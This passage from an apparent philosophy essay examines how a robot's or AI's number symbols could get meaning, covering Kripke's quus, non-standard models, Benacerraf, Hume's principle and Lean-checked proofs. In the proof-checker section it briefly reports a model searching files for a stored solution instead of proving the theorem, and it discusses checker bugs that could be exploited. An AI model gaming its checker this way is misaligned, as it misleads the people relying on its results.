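A better reply challenges the second premise, because people and machines do interact with collections of three things. In *Realism in Mathematics*, Maddy (1990) argues that people can perceive sets of ordinary objects. *Some Recent Existential Appeals to Mathematical Experience* (Shaffer, 2006) quotes Maddy's main example, in which Steve needs two eggs for a recipe, opens a carton and sees three. According to Maddy, he has perceived a set of three eggs, and the set helped cause his belief that there are three, just as a hand in good light helps cause the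 belief that there is a hand. Jaegwon Kim went further, suggesting that when a child draws dots on paper, the class of dots moves with the paper and ceases to exist when the paper is burned. If so, the set of parcels on the robot's trolley isn't abstract.

One could object that only the individual eggs affect Steve. Light reaches him from each egg, and adding the set of eggs doesn't seem to explain anything more. The set also isn't the number three, since there are many other sets of three things. At most, the number is a property that all these sets share.

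A property can still make a causal difference. For example, adding a parcel to the trolley changes the robot's count. To show that number caused the change, we have to hold other properties fixed, which is difficult. *Number As a Primary Perceptual Attribute* (2015) notes that putting more apples on a table also increases the area they cover and brings them closer together. Similarly, a robot that seems to count parcels might be weighing them. To test this, we could swap three heavy parcels for three light ones, and then swap those for four with the same total weight. If the robot's state follows the number through changes like these, it is a good candidate for a state about three parcels.

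Animals and people seem to have states of this kind. In *Natural Number and Natural Geometry*, Elizabeth Spelke describes two ancient systems, one for tracking small numbers of objects and one for estimating and comparing the sizes of sets. Evidence for both comes from animals, infants, and adults in many cultures. In *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model* (2024), Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues built a neural network that could count objects it had not been trained on and reproduced several features of how people count.

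Shaffer objects that Maddy and Kim don't explain how the body could detect sets or numbers, since the eye detects light. There is now at least a partial answer. *Origins of Mathematical Intuitions* (Dehaene, 2009) describes a brain system in the intraparietal sulcus of both hemispheres that extracts the number of items in a set. This is good evidence that number can affect perception, though it doesn't show that sets exist in addition to their members. Maddy's case for the existence of sets rests mainly on the role of mathematics in science.

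Perceiving a number also requires first selecting what to count. Halberda, Sires and Feigenson (2006), in *Multiple spatially overlapped sets can be enumerated in parallel*, observe that any natural scene contains a potentially limitless number of sets, but a person is aware of how many items are in only a few of them. The robot's trolley might hold three parcels for two residents, and the parcels would have eighteen cardboard faces in total. The trolley's contents cause the robot to represent the number three only because it is counting parcels. This isn't a serious problem for a causal theory if "parcel" has its own causal grounding.

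### Where contact with collections runs out

People can quickly and accurately report how many objects they see only up to about four, though Kim, citing a study from 1949, put the limit at seven. For larger sets, the brain uses what Carey (2001), in *Cognitive Foundations of Arithmetic*, calls analog magnitudes, in which a physical quantity grows in proportion to the number of things. Suppose this quantity varies by about 10% from one occasion to the next. It would usually distinguish three parcels from four, but 100 parcels and 101 would have almost the same effect on it. On a causal theory, a given magnitude could then refer to "about a hundred", but not to exactly 100.

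The robot can do better by counting parcels one at a time, but it then needs an ordered list of symbols and a rule for producing the next one. Benacerraf suggested in 1965 that people probably learn the first few numbers from collections of those sizes and then learn how to generate "the rest". The rule lets the robot use a symbol for 10¹⁰⁰, although it could never encounter that many parcels because the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

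Zero raises a different problem. An empty trolley can switch on a state for "no parcels", but the trolley also contains no letters or bicycles. If a set exists only where its members are, as Kim's class of dots does, the empty set has no location.

A robot can interact with only finitely many things, but in arithmetic every number has a successor, the next number after it. The robot's experience would have been exactly the same if the numbers stopped at 10¹⁰⁰. So contact with collections of objects may ground symbols for small numbers and rough quantities, but it doesn't explain how the robot could represent a sequence that never ends.

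### Plus and quus

We can also see examples of addition. Kim's case is seeing that three pebbles and two pebbles make five. In 1982 Saul Kripke, developing an idea from Wittgenstein, asked how a finite number of examples could determine which function "+" stands for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out his argument. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic replies that they should have answered 5, because by "+" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

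x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;

x quus y = 5, otherwise.

The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 and that the person remembers everything they have done. The sceptic asks what makes it true that the person meant plus rather than quus, when all their past answers fit both equally well.

Suppose our robot adds the parcels from two vans each morning. After ten years, its log contains 3,000 sums, none above 200. The program stores each total in one byte, which holds only the numbers from 0 to 255 and starts again at 0 after 255. If one van brought 200 parcels and the other brought 100, the robot would record 300 − 256 = 44. The function it computes agrees with ordinary addition on every sum in the log. So does a function that matches addition up to totals of 10²⁰ and gives 5 for any larger total. The robot's past interactions with parcels don't favour any of these functions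 over the others.

We might say that adding two groups of parcels means putting them together and counting the result, a reply Kripke considered using heaps of marbles. The sceptic can answer that by "count" the person meant "quount", which is the same as counting except that it gives 5 when a heap combines two others, at least one of which has 57 or more marbles. Any rule we use to interpret "+" seems to need interpreting in turn.

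This resembles the disjunction problem, but further tests help less. Testing the robot in a building with many glass doors could show whether its symbol means "open door" or "open door or closed glass door". With addition, each new sum rules out some functions but leaves infinitely many others. Selection history doesn't help either, because training kept the adding routine for getting certain totals right, and the remaining functions all give those same totals.

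### What the robot would answer

A natural reply is to consider what the robot would do as well as what it has done. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if someone dropped it. On the dispositional view, to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum. This rules out quus for someone who would answer 125, even if nobody ever asks.

One of Kripke's three objections concerns mistakes. Suppose someone always forgets to carry, and so answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If their dispositions fix what they mean, they mean some function other than addition, and 28 is correct. Similarly, the robot would mean clock addition, and 44 would be the right answer for 200 + 100.

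Contact with parcels can help with this. A robot that recorded 300 parcels as 44 would stop work with 256 still to deliver. If its training had included days like that, 44 could count as an error under the selection accounts, but only for totals that the building could hold.

Kripke's second objection is that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for a person to read in a lifetime, so nobody has any disposition to add them. We can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, and then a person's dispositions don't determine which function the person means. Giving the robot more memory would let it add longer numbers, but some numbers would still be too long for it.

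Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend beyond what can happen. A glass is disposed to break on a planet near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Perhaps a person would likewise give the sum if their present dispositions could operate on enormous numbers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Paul Boghossian thinks the cases differ because the glass can stay the same on the distant planet, while the person might need a brain the size of the universe. They could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't show that they have the potential to be world champion.

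The objection Kripke considered most important is that what a person means by "plus" determines what they should answer, while a disposition determines only what they would answer. Selection history can set a standard for what an agent should answer, but only for totals like those in training.

Kripke also discussed the idea that a machine settles the question by embodying the function. Physical machines are finite and sometimes break down. To decide which of the robot's answers result from breakdowns, we would need to know which function it is supposed to compute. An engineer could tell us, but then the meaning of the robot's "+" would only be derived from the engineer.

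The philosopher David Lewis thought that adding is a more natural thing to mean than "quadding," because all cases of adding are alike, whereas quadding switches to something else when the numbers get large. Rupert similarly proposes that only natural kinds can be the referents of basic symbols. Boghossian doubts that the notion of naturalness used for physical properties also applies to mathematical functions. But even if Lewis is right, the naturalness of addition doesn't affect the robot's circuits. Causal contact would rule out some functions, but something other than causation would have to single out one of the rest.

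### Which objects the numbers are

Suppose someone did answer Kripke and fixed the correct result of every sum. It could still be unclear which objects the sums are about.

Mathematicians describe the numbers with axioms, such as the axiom that every number has a successor. A model of the axioms is any collection of objects that makes them all true. The ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on are one model, but logicians have known since the 1930s that there are also non-standard models, which contain extra "numbers" larger than all the ordinary ones.

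The axioms of arithmetic have non-standard models, which contain numbers larger than every ordinary number. To show this, we can add a name, c, to the axioms, along with the endless list of statements c > 0, c > 1, c > 2, and so on. Any finite selection from this list is true of the ordinary numbers if c names a large enough one. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, if every finite selection of statements has a model, all the statements together have one. In that model, c is larger than every ordinary number. The same argument works if we replace the axioms with all the true statements of arithmetic, so even a robot that accepted all those truths might be referring to the numbers of a non-standard model.

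Counting parcels doesn't rule out non-standard models of arithmetic, because every count is an ordinary number and those models contain all the ordinary numbers as well as extra ones. First-order logic generalises about numbers but not about sets of numbers. A stronger language that refers to all sets of numbers can exclude the extra numbers, but then we have to explain how "all" comes to cover every set.

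Benacerraf's 1965 paper reveals a further uncertainty, which affects even small numbers. He imagines two children, Ernie and Johnny, who learn about sets first. Their parents then tell them which sets are the numbers. Both start from the empty set, ∅, which has no members, but they learn different definitions:

| | Ernie | Johnny |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |
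| Successor of n | The set containing n and all of n's members | The set containing only n |
| Does 3 belong to 17? | Yes | No |
| How many members does 17 have? | 17 | 1 |

The children agree about every sum and every count of marbles, and disagree only about questions that ordinary arithmetic never raises, such as whether 3 belongs to 17. Benacerraf argued that if the number three were one of these sets, there would have to be some reason to think so. He found none, and concluded that numbers aren't sets.

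Avron and Grabmayr (2023), in *Breaking the Tie*, reply that mathematical practice favours Ernie's definition, which comes from John von Neumann. Steinhart, in *Why Numbers are Sets*, agrees, partly because this definition makes each number the set of all smaller numbers, including zero. These may be good reasons for mathematicians to prefer it, but they don't concern a robot's interaction with its parcels. Maddy's account of perception doesn't settle the question either, because the set that Steve sees contains eggs and neither child's number three does.

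### Sufficient but not necessary

Many causal theorists accept that their theories don't cover symbols for numbers and functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically answer, as Fodor does, that the right causal connection is sufficient but not necessary for meaning. Stampe and Dretske also stated their theories this way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it ad hoc to exempt symbols for unicorns and the planet Vulcan from the causal account, which would both be physical things if they existed. There is a principled reason to exempt symbols for numbers, because numbers could not cause a symbol. Some thoughts about the mind may also need an exemption, such as "this thought is false", which is about itself but cannot cause itself.

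The retreat also fits Benacerraf's demand that sentences about cities and sentences about numbers be true in the same way. He expected any differences between them to lie in how their names and predicates refer. So "New York" could refer to a city through a causal connection, and "17" to a number through something else, without changing what it takes for a sentence to be true.

This means giving up the coverage claim, unless someone can build number symbols and logical words from causally grounded symbols. The necessity claim can still hold, because it concerns whole systems. Perhaps the robot needs some contact with the world before any of its symbols can refer, even though "3" doesn't need contact with the number three. But a causal theorist who explains "3" and "parcel" in different ways still has to explain how the two symbols combine, since "3 parcels left" is true or false depending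 on what is on the trolley.

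## Other sources of meaning for mathematical symbols

If causal contact can't connect "3" to a number, the symbol may get its meaning from the way a system reasons with it. A symbol's inferential role is the pattern of inferences to and from statements that contain it, and on some theories this role is its meaning. "And" is a simple example. From "the door is open" and "the lobby is empty", the robot may infer "the door is open and the lobby is empty". From the combined statement, it may infer either part. Someone who follows these rules seems to know everything about what "and" means.

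Addition has rules too. If S(x) is the successor of x, so that S(0) is 1, the usual axioms are

x + 0 = x

x + S(y) = S(x + y).

To work out 3 + 2, we use the second axiom twice and then the first:

3 + 2 = S(3 + 1) = S(S(3 + 0)) = S(S(3)) = 5.

The axioms give one answer for every pair of numbers, including pairs the robot will never meet. They also exclude quus. Since 56 quus 56 is 112, the second axiom would require 56 quus 57 to be 113, but it is 5. Kripke's sceptic could still ask why "every pair" covers numbers that nobody has used.

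The two axioms don't exclude the robot's one-byte addition, because a system in which 0 follows 255 satisfies both. To exclude it, we need a further axiom, that 0 is not the successor of any number. So the role of "+" depends on the whole group of axioms for "+", "S" and "0", not just on its own two.

### A symbol whose rules prove anything

In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior invented a word, "tonk", to show that rules are not enough for meaning. It has two rules:

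1. From A, infer "A tonk B".
2. From "A tonk B", infer B.

Suppose our robot knows that the door is open. The first rule lets it infer "the door is open tonk every parcel is at its flat", and the second lets it infer from this that every parcel is at its flat. It could prove anything else in the same way. If every set of rules gave a word a meaning, "tonk" would have one. Prior concluded that a word must already mean something before we can tell which inferences with it are valid.

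Nuel Belnap replied in 1962 that the rules for a new word must fit the inferences we already accept. They must not let us prove a statement that doesn't contain the word unless we could already prove it. "And" passes this test because its second set of rules only gives back what we put in. "Tonk" fails because we put in a statement about a door and get out one about parcels. The reply is good because we can apply the test from the rules alone, without first asking what the word means.

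But the axioms of arithmetic fail the test in its strict form. They imply that 0 and 1 are different, so they prove that there are at least two things, which logic alone can't prove. A weaker test requires only that the axioms prove nothing new about things other than numbers. Hartry Field argued in 1980 that good mathematics passes a test of this kind. The robot can use arithmetic to prove that 5 − 2 = 3, but not that there are any parcels on its trolley.

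Even if "3" passes the weaker test, that doesn't give it a referent. The word "and" doesn't need a referent, but "3" looks like a name, and the rules for using a name may fit many different objects without determining which one it refers to.

### Whether the axioms describe one structure

In 1888 Richard Dedekind proved that a slightly richer set of axioms describes only one structure. Besides the axioms about successors, it includes induction: if a set contains 0 and the successor of every number in the set, then it contains every number. Induction is a second-order axiom, which means that it generalizes over sets of numbers as well as over numbers.

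The proof takes two systems that satisfy the axioms and pairs the first system's 0 with the second's, then pairs their successors, and so on. The set of numbers in the first system that have a partner contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by induction it contains every number in that system. The same is true of the second system, so the two match exactly, or are isomorphic. A non-standard model violates the induction axiom because its ordinary numbers form a set that contains 0 and the successor of each member but leaves out the extra numbers.

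The proof relies on "any set" covering every set. In 1950 Leon Henkin showed how to interpret the same axioms so that "any set" covers only a limited collection of sets. If the set of ordinary numbers isn't in that collection, induction no longer excludes the extra numbers. Adding another axiom to specify that we mean all sets doesn't help, because a sceptic can reinterpret that axiom too.

Charles Parsons proposed a way to do without talk of all sets. Suppose two robots each accept induction for any condition they can express, including conditions they learn from each other. Each can then use the other's number words in its own inductions, and they can prove that their number sequences match. This rules out the case where one robot has extra numbers and the other can say so. But both robots could still have the same extra numbers, which neither can describe. The two sides disagree mainly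 about whether this possibility is worth worrying about. I think it is much less worrying than the original problem, because no conversation or calculation could reveal it.

Even a unique structure doesn't determine which objects the numbers are, since Ernie's and Johnny's sets both have that structure. Structuralists accept this and say that "3" refers to a position in the structure, the one three steps after 0.

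### How children learn the number words

In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the psychologist Susan Carey describes how children might get from small collections to exact numbers without being taught Dedekind's axioms. Much of the evidence comes from a task that Karen Wynn used in the early 1990s, in which an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of toys. Many two-year-olds can recite the number words up to ten but hand over a random handful whatever number they hear. They first learn to give exactly one toy when asked for one. Some months later they learn "two", and later still "three". Then, usually at about three and a half or four, they start to count out the right number for the other number words they know.

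On Carey's account, the memorised list of number words at first means almost nothing to the child. The child can keep track of up to three or four objects without the list, and learns to connect the first few words with collections of those sizes. The child then notices that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object to the collection. By extending this pattern to the rest of the list, the child works out that "seven" means one more than "six".

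Studies of people without long count lists support the claim that the list matters. In 2004 Pierre Pica and colleagues found that speakers of Mundurukú, an Amazonian language with few number words, were about as good as French speakers at approximate comparisons of large sets of dots. They did much worse at exact subtraction once the sets had more than four or five dots.

Lance Rips and colleagues objected in 2006 that the parallel doesn't lead to the natural numbers unless the child already assumes something like them. The first few words fit a list that returns to its beginning as well as they fit one that never ends. Our robot's one-byte counter is a list of the first kind, and it counts correctly up to 255. Eric Margolis and Stephen Laurence replied that every generalisation from a few examples faces the same difficulty, and we don't usually conclude that children can't generalise.

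That reply seems right about "seven", since the child has learned a list in which seven comes after six. It is weaker for the idea that numbers never end, which children seem to learn later than Carey describes. In 2012 Kathryn Davidson and colleagues tested children who could already count out the right number of toys. Many of them couldn't choose the right new number word when an experimenter added one object to a box holding a known number. Pierina Cheung and colleagues found in 2017 that children generally don't understand that every number has a successor until about two years after they learn to count out collections. Carey's account therefore explains the first exact number words better than the infinite sequence.

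### Pairing parcels with doormats

A child who counts toys pairs each toy with one word. Pairing also works without any number words. If the robot leaves one parcel on every doormat, and has no parcels or doormats left over, there are as many parcels as doormats. Gottlob Frege made this idea exact in 1884, in what philosophers now call Hume's principle:

the number of Fs = the number of Gs if and only if we can pair the Fs one-to-one with the Gs.

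Frege didn't think the principle was enough to define number, but Crispin Wright, who revived the idea in 1983, and other neo-Fregeans do. On their view, the principle explains what "the number of" means, as a definition would, and lets us refer to numbers without interacting with them.

The principle also gives us particular numbers. Nothing differs from itself, so 0 is the number of things that differ from themselves. Then 1 is the number of things identical to 0, and 2 is the number of things that are either 0 or 1. Each number is how many numbers come before it, so there is always another one, even if the world contains only a few parcels. With second-order logic, Hume's principle implies all of Dedekind's axioms.

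The pairing principle explains how "3" and "parcel" combine. 3 is the number of items in the list 0, 1, 2, so "3 parcels left" is true exactly when the robot could pair its remaining parcels one-to-one with 0, 1 and 2. "Parcel" can get its referent through causal contact, and "3" through the pairing principle. The robot can also do the pairing physically, by touching each parcel once as it goes through its list of symbols.

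Frege himself objected that we can use Hume's principle to determine whether the number of parcels equals the number of doormats, but not whether the number of parcels is Julius Caesar. Another objection is that similar-looking principles can lead to contradictions. Frege later relied on one about collections, and Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from it. George Boolos found a principle of the same form that can be true only if there are finitely many things, whereas Hume's principle requires infinitely many. Since the two can't both be true, laying down a principle as a definition isn't enough to make it true. We need a reason to choose between them, just as we needed a reason to reject "tonk".

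### Training against a proof checker

A system can also get feedback on its mathematical reasoning from a proof checker. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked, usually by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Its core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows the rules and whether the whole proof establishes the stated theorem.

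Google DeepMind (2024) trained AlphaProof in this way. AlphaProof combined a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning method that had earlier mastered chess and Go. Another model first translated a large collection of mathematical problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for steps that would prove or disprove each statement. Training on the proofs that Lean accepted made AlphaProof more likely to propose similar steps, so it could then solve harder problems. Together with a system for geometry, AlphaProof earned 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal score.

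Newer systems often use Lean's feedback while they work on a problem, without changing the model's parameters. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) gives general-purpose models a file containing an unproved theorem. Each time the model edits the file, Lean returns any errors and a list of what remains to be proved. In the prompt's example, the model proves n + 0 = n by splitting it into a case for 0 and a case for n + 1, reading the two goals that Lean returns, and proving each one. (Lean could accept this theorem immediately, because it defines addition by the two equations above.) With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of 672 problems from a university competition. *Eureka* (2026) reports the same score for an open-weight model with no special training for the task.

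This is two-way causal interaction, since the model changes a file, a computer runs the kernel, and the result changes what the model does next. But the number 0 takes no part in it. If we renamed all the symbols consistently, Lean would accept the same proofs, just as the robot's program ran as before with G17 in place of "DOOR-OPEN". The checker enforces rules of inference, so training against it is a direct way to give a model's symbols an inferential role. It doesn't teach the model to apply those symbols to parcels, so a model with only this training could prove that 3 + 2 = 5 but couldn't tell whether there were five parcels on a trolley.

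As with the delivery scanner, training could select a model's states for tracking either what follows from the axioms or what the checker accepts, and these differ if the checker has a bug. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that people found several such bugs in Lean's kernel and other checkers in 2026, but had not seen an AI agent try to exploit one without being asked to. However, Moalla and colleagues saw a model search the computer's files for a stored solution instead of working on the proof, and they now tell it in the prompt that there is no stored solution to find.

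### Checked proofs of the wrong statement

A checker can work perfectly and still certify a statement that nobody intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone could write a Lean statement named "FermatsLastTheorem" that makes this claim about all natural numbers, and the name would not affect how the kernel checks it. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

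Lean would reject any proof of that statement but accept a disproof. This happened to Moalla and colleagues with the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. A formal version in a public collection lacked one of the conjecture's assumptions. Their system found a short disproof, which Lean accepted. The disproof was correct for the flawed version but did not apply to the conjecture itself.

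*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes many such mistakes in the collection, whose developers had fixed 291 by then. In about half, the person writing the formal version had misrepresented the original, for example by leaving out an assumption. About a third came from overlooking how Lean treats its own symbols. In one case, a definition was supposed to pick out polynomials whose coefficients are all odd. But it also covered the coefficients above the polynomial's highest power, which are all 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the definition.

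Sometimes the original problem statement is unclear too. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an AI system produced a Lean proof for a problem posed by Paul Erdős, but the posted version was so vague that nobody was sure what Erdős had meant. Lean could verify the proof of one reading but couldn't determine which reading was right.

People look for mistakes in a formal definition partly by testing what follows from it. *Formal Conjectures* contains 2,144 simple test statements, most with proofs, meant to show that definitions behave as expected. Buzzard discusses a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups that depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. No one he had met claimed to have checked them all carefully, and he thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that an AI system had proved it. This is reasonable, because a mistake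 in the definitions would probably have made the statement false.

These methods suit the view that inferential role gives mathematical symbols their meaning. But mathematicians still have to decide which consequences to expect, using an understanding of the original problem that the checker can't supply.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The largest test of what a system can do with such feedback came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which for suitable s is the infinite sum

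ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend the Riemann zeta function to nearly all complex numbers. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the Riemann hypothesis states that every other zero has real part ½. If true, the hypothesis would tightly limit how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced.

AI systems had already made progress on the problem. In August, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) announced that Claude had increased the proportion of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis. In October, an AI system proved the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the proof.

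On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He had found the proof with Claude. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof, including two that come with formal proofs of their own reliability. Two comparisons confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

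David Loeffler and Michael Stoll had already described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. So the proof avoids the mistake in the Poincaré case, relying on people's judgement about what the symbols mean as well as on the checkers.

*Formal Conjectures* records other results from 2026 that people confirmed against statements written in advance. One is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem about polynomials. Another is OpenAI's proof that certain equations for fluid flow can break down when an outside force acts on the fluid.

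### Why rival theories can accept these proofs

When we ask whether a chatbot's word "door" refers to doors, we can compare the chatbot with people who have opened doors. Mathematics offers no such comparison. Neither Claude nor Riemann ever had causal contact with a zero of the zeta function, so a lack of contact can't be a reason to deny reference to Claude's symbols while granting it to Riemann's.

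The proof discussed in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) is strong evidence that a system can reason very well about mathematical objects without causal contact with them. It isn't a counterexample to the necessity claim, because Claude learned from text by people who count and measure things, and worked with a mathematician and a checker. Torres also points out that the checks don't explain the proof, so they don't show that anyone yet understands it as a whole.

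The proof doesn't determine what its symbols refer to either, because a theorem that follows from axioms is true in every structure that satisfies them, including any non-standard models. Lean builds its numbers from types, a different foundation from sets, and Hales explains that mathematicians can translate between the two. Nobody thinks that Alpöge and Claude proved something about types and left Riemann's question open. A system has to follow the rules correctly to find or check the proof, but nothing has to single out one structure as the referent.

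Very different theories of reference can therefore accept the result. If a symbol's meaning is its role in inference, Claude's "ζ" has the right role. If the symbol refers to a position in a unique structure, the proof is about that structure, because the rules of inference never lead from truths to falsehoods. An externalist can hold that "ζ" refers to Riemann's function because Claude learned the symbol from people who used it that way. Field, who denies that numbers exist, can say that the proof establishes what follows from the axioms. Searle could say that Lean matches symbols by shape, as the man in the Chinese Room does, and that mathematicians supply the meaning.

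These theories do disagree about statements that the axioms leave open. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms like these leaves some statements of arithmetic that can be neither proved nor disproved from it. Each of those statements is true or false if the numbers are a unique structure, but some may be neither if the rules alone give the symbols their meaning. A proof checker that uses the same axioms can't settle this disagreement, because those axioms allow no proof of any of those statements or of its negation.
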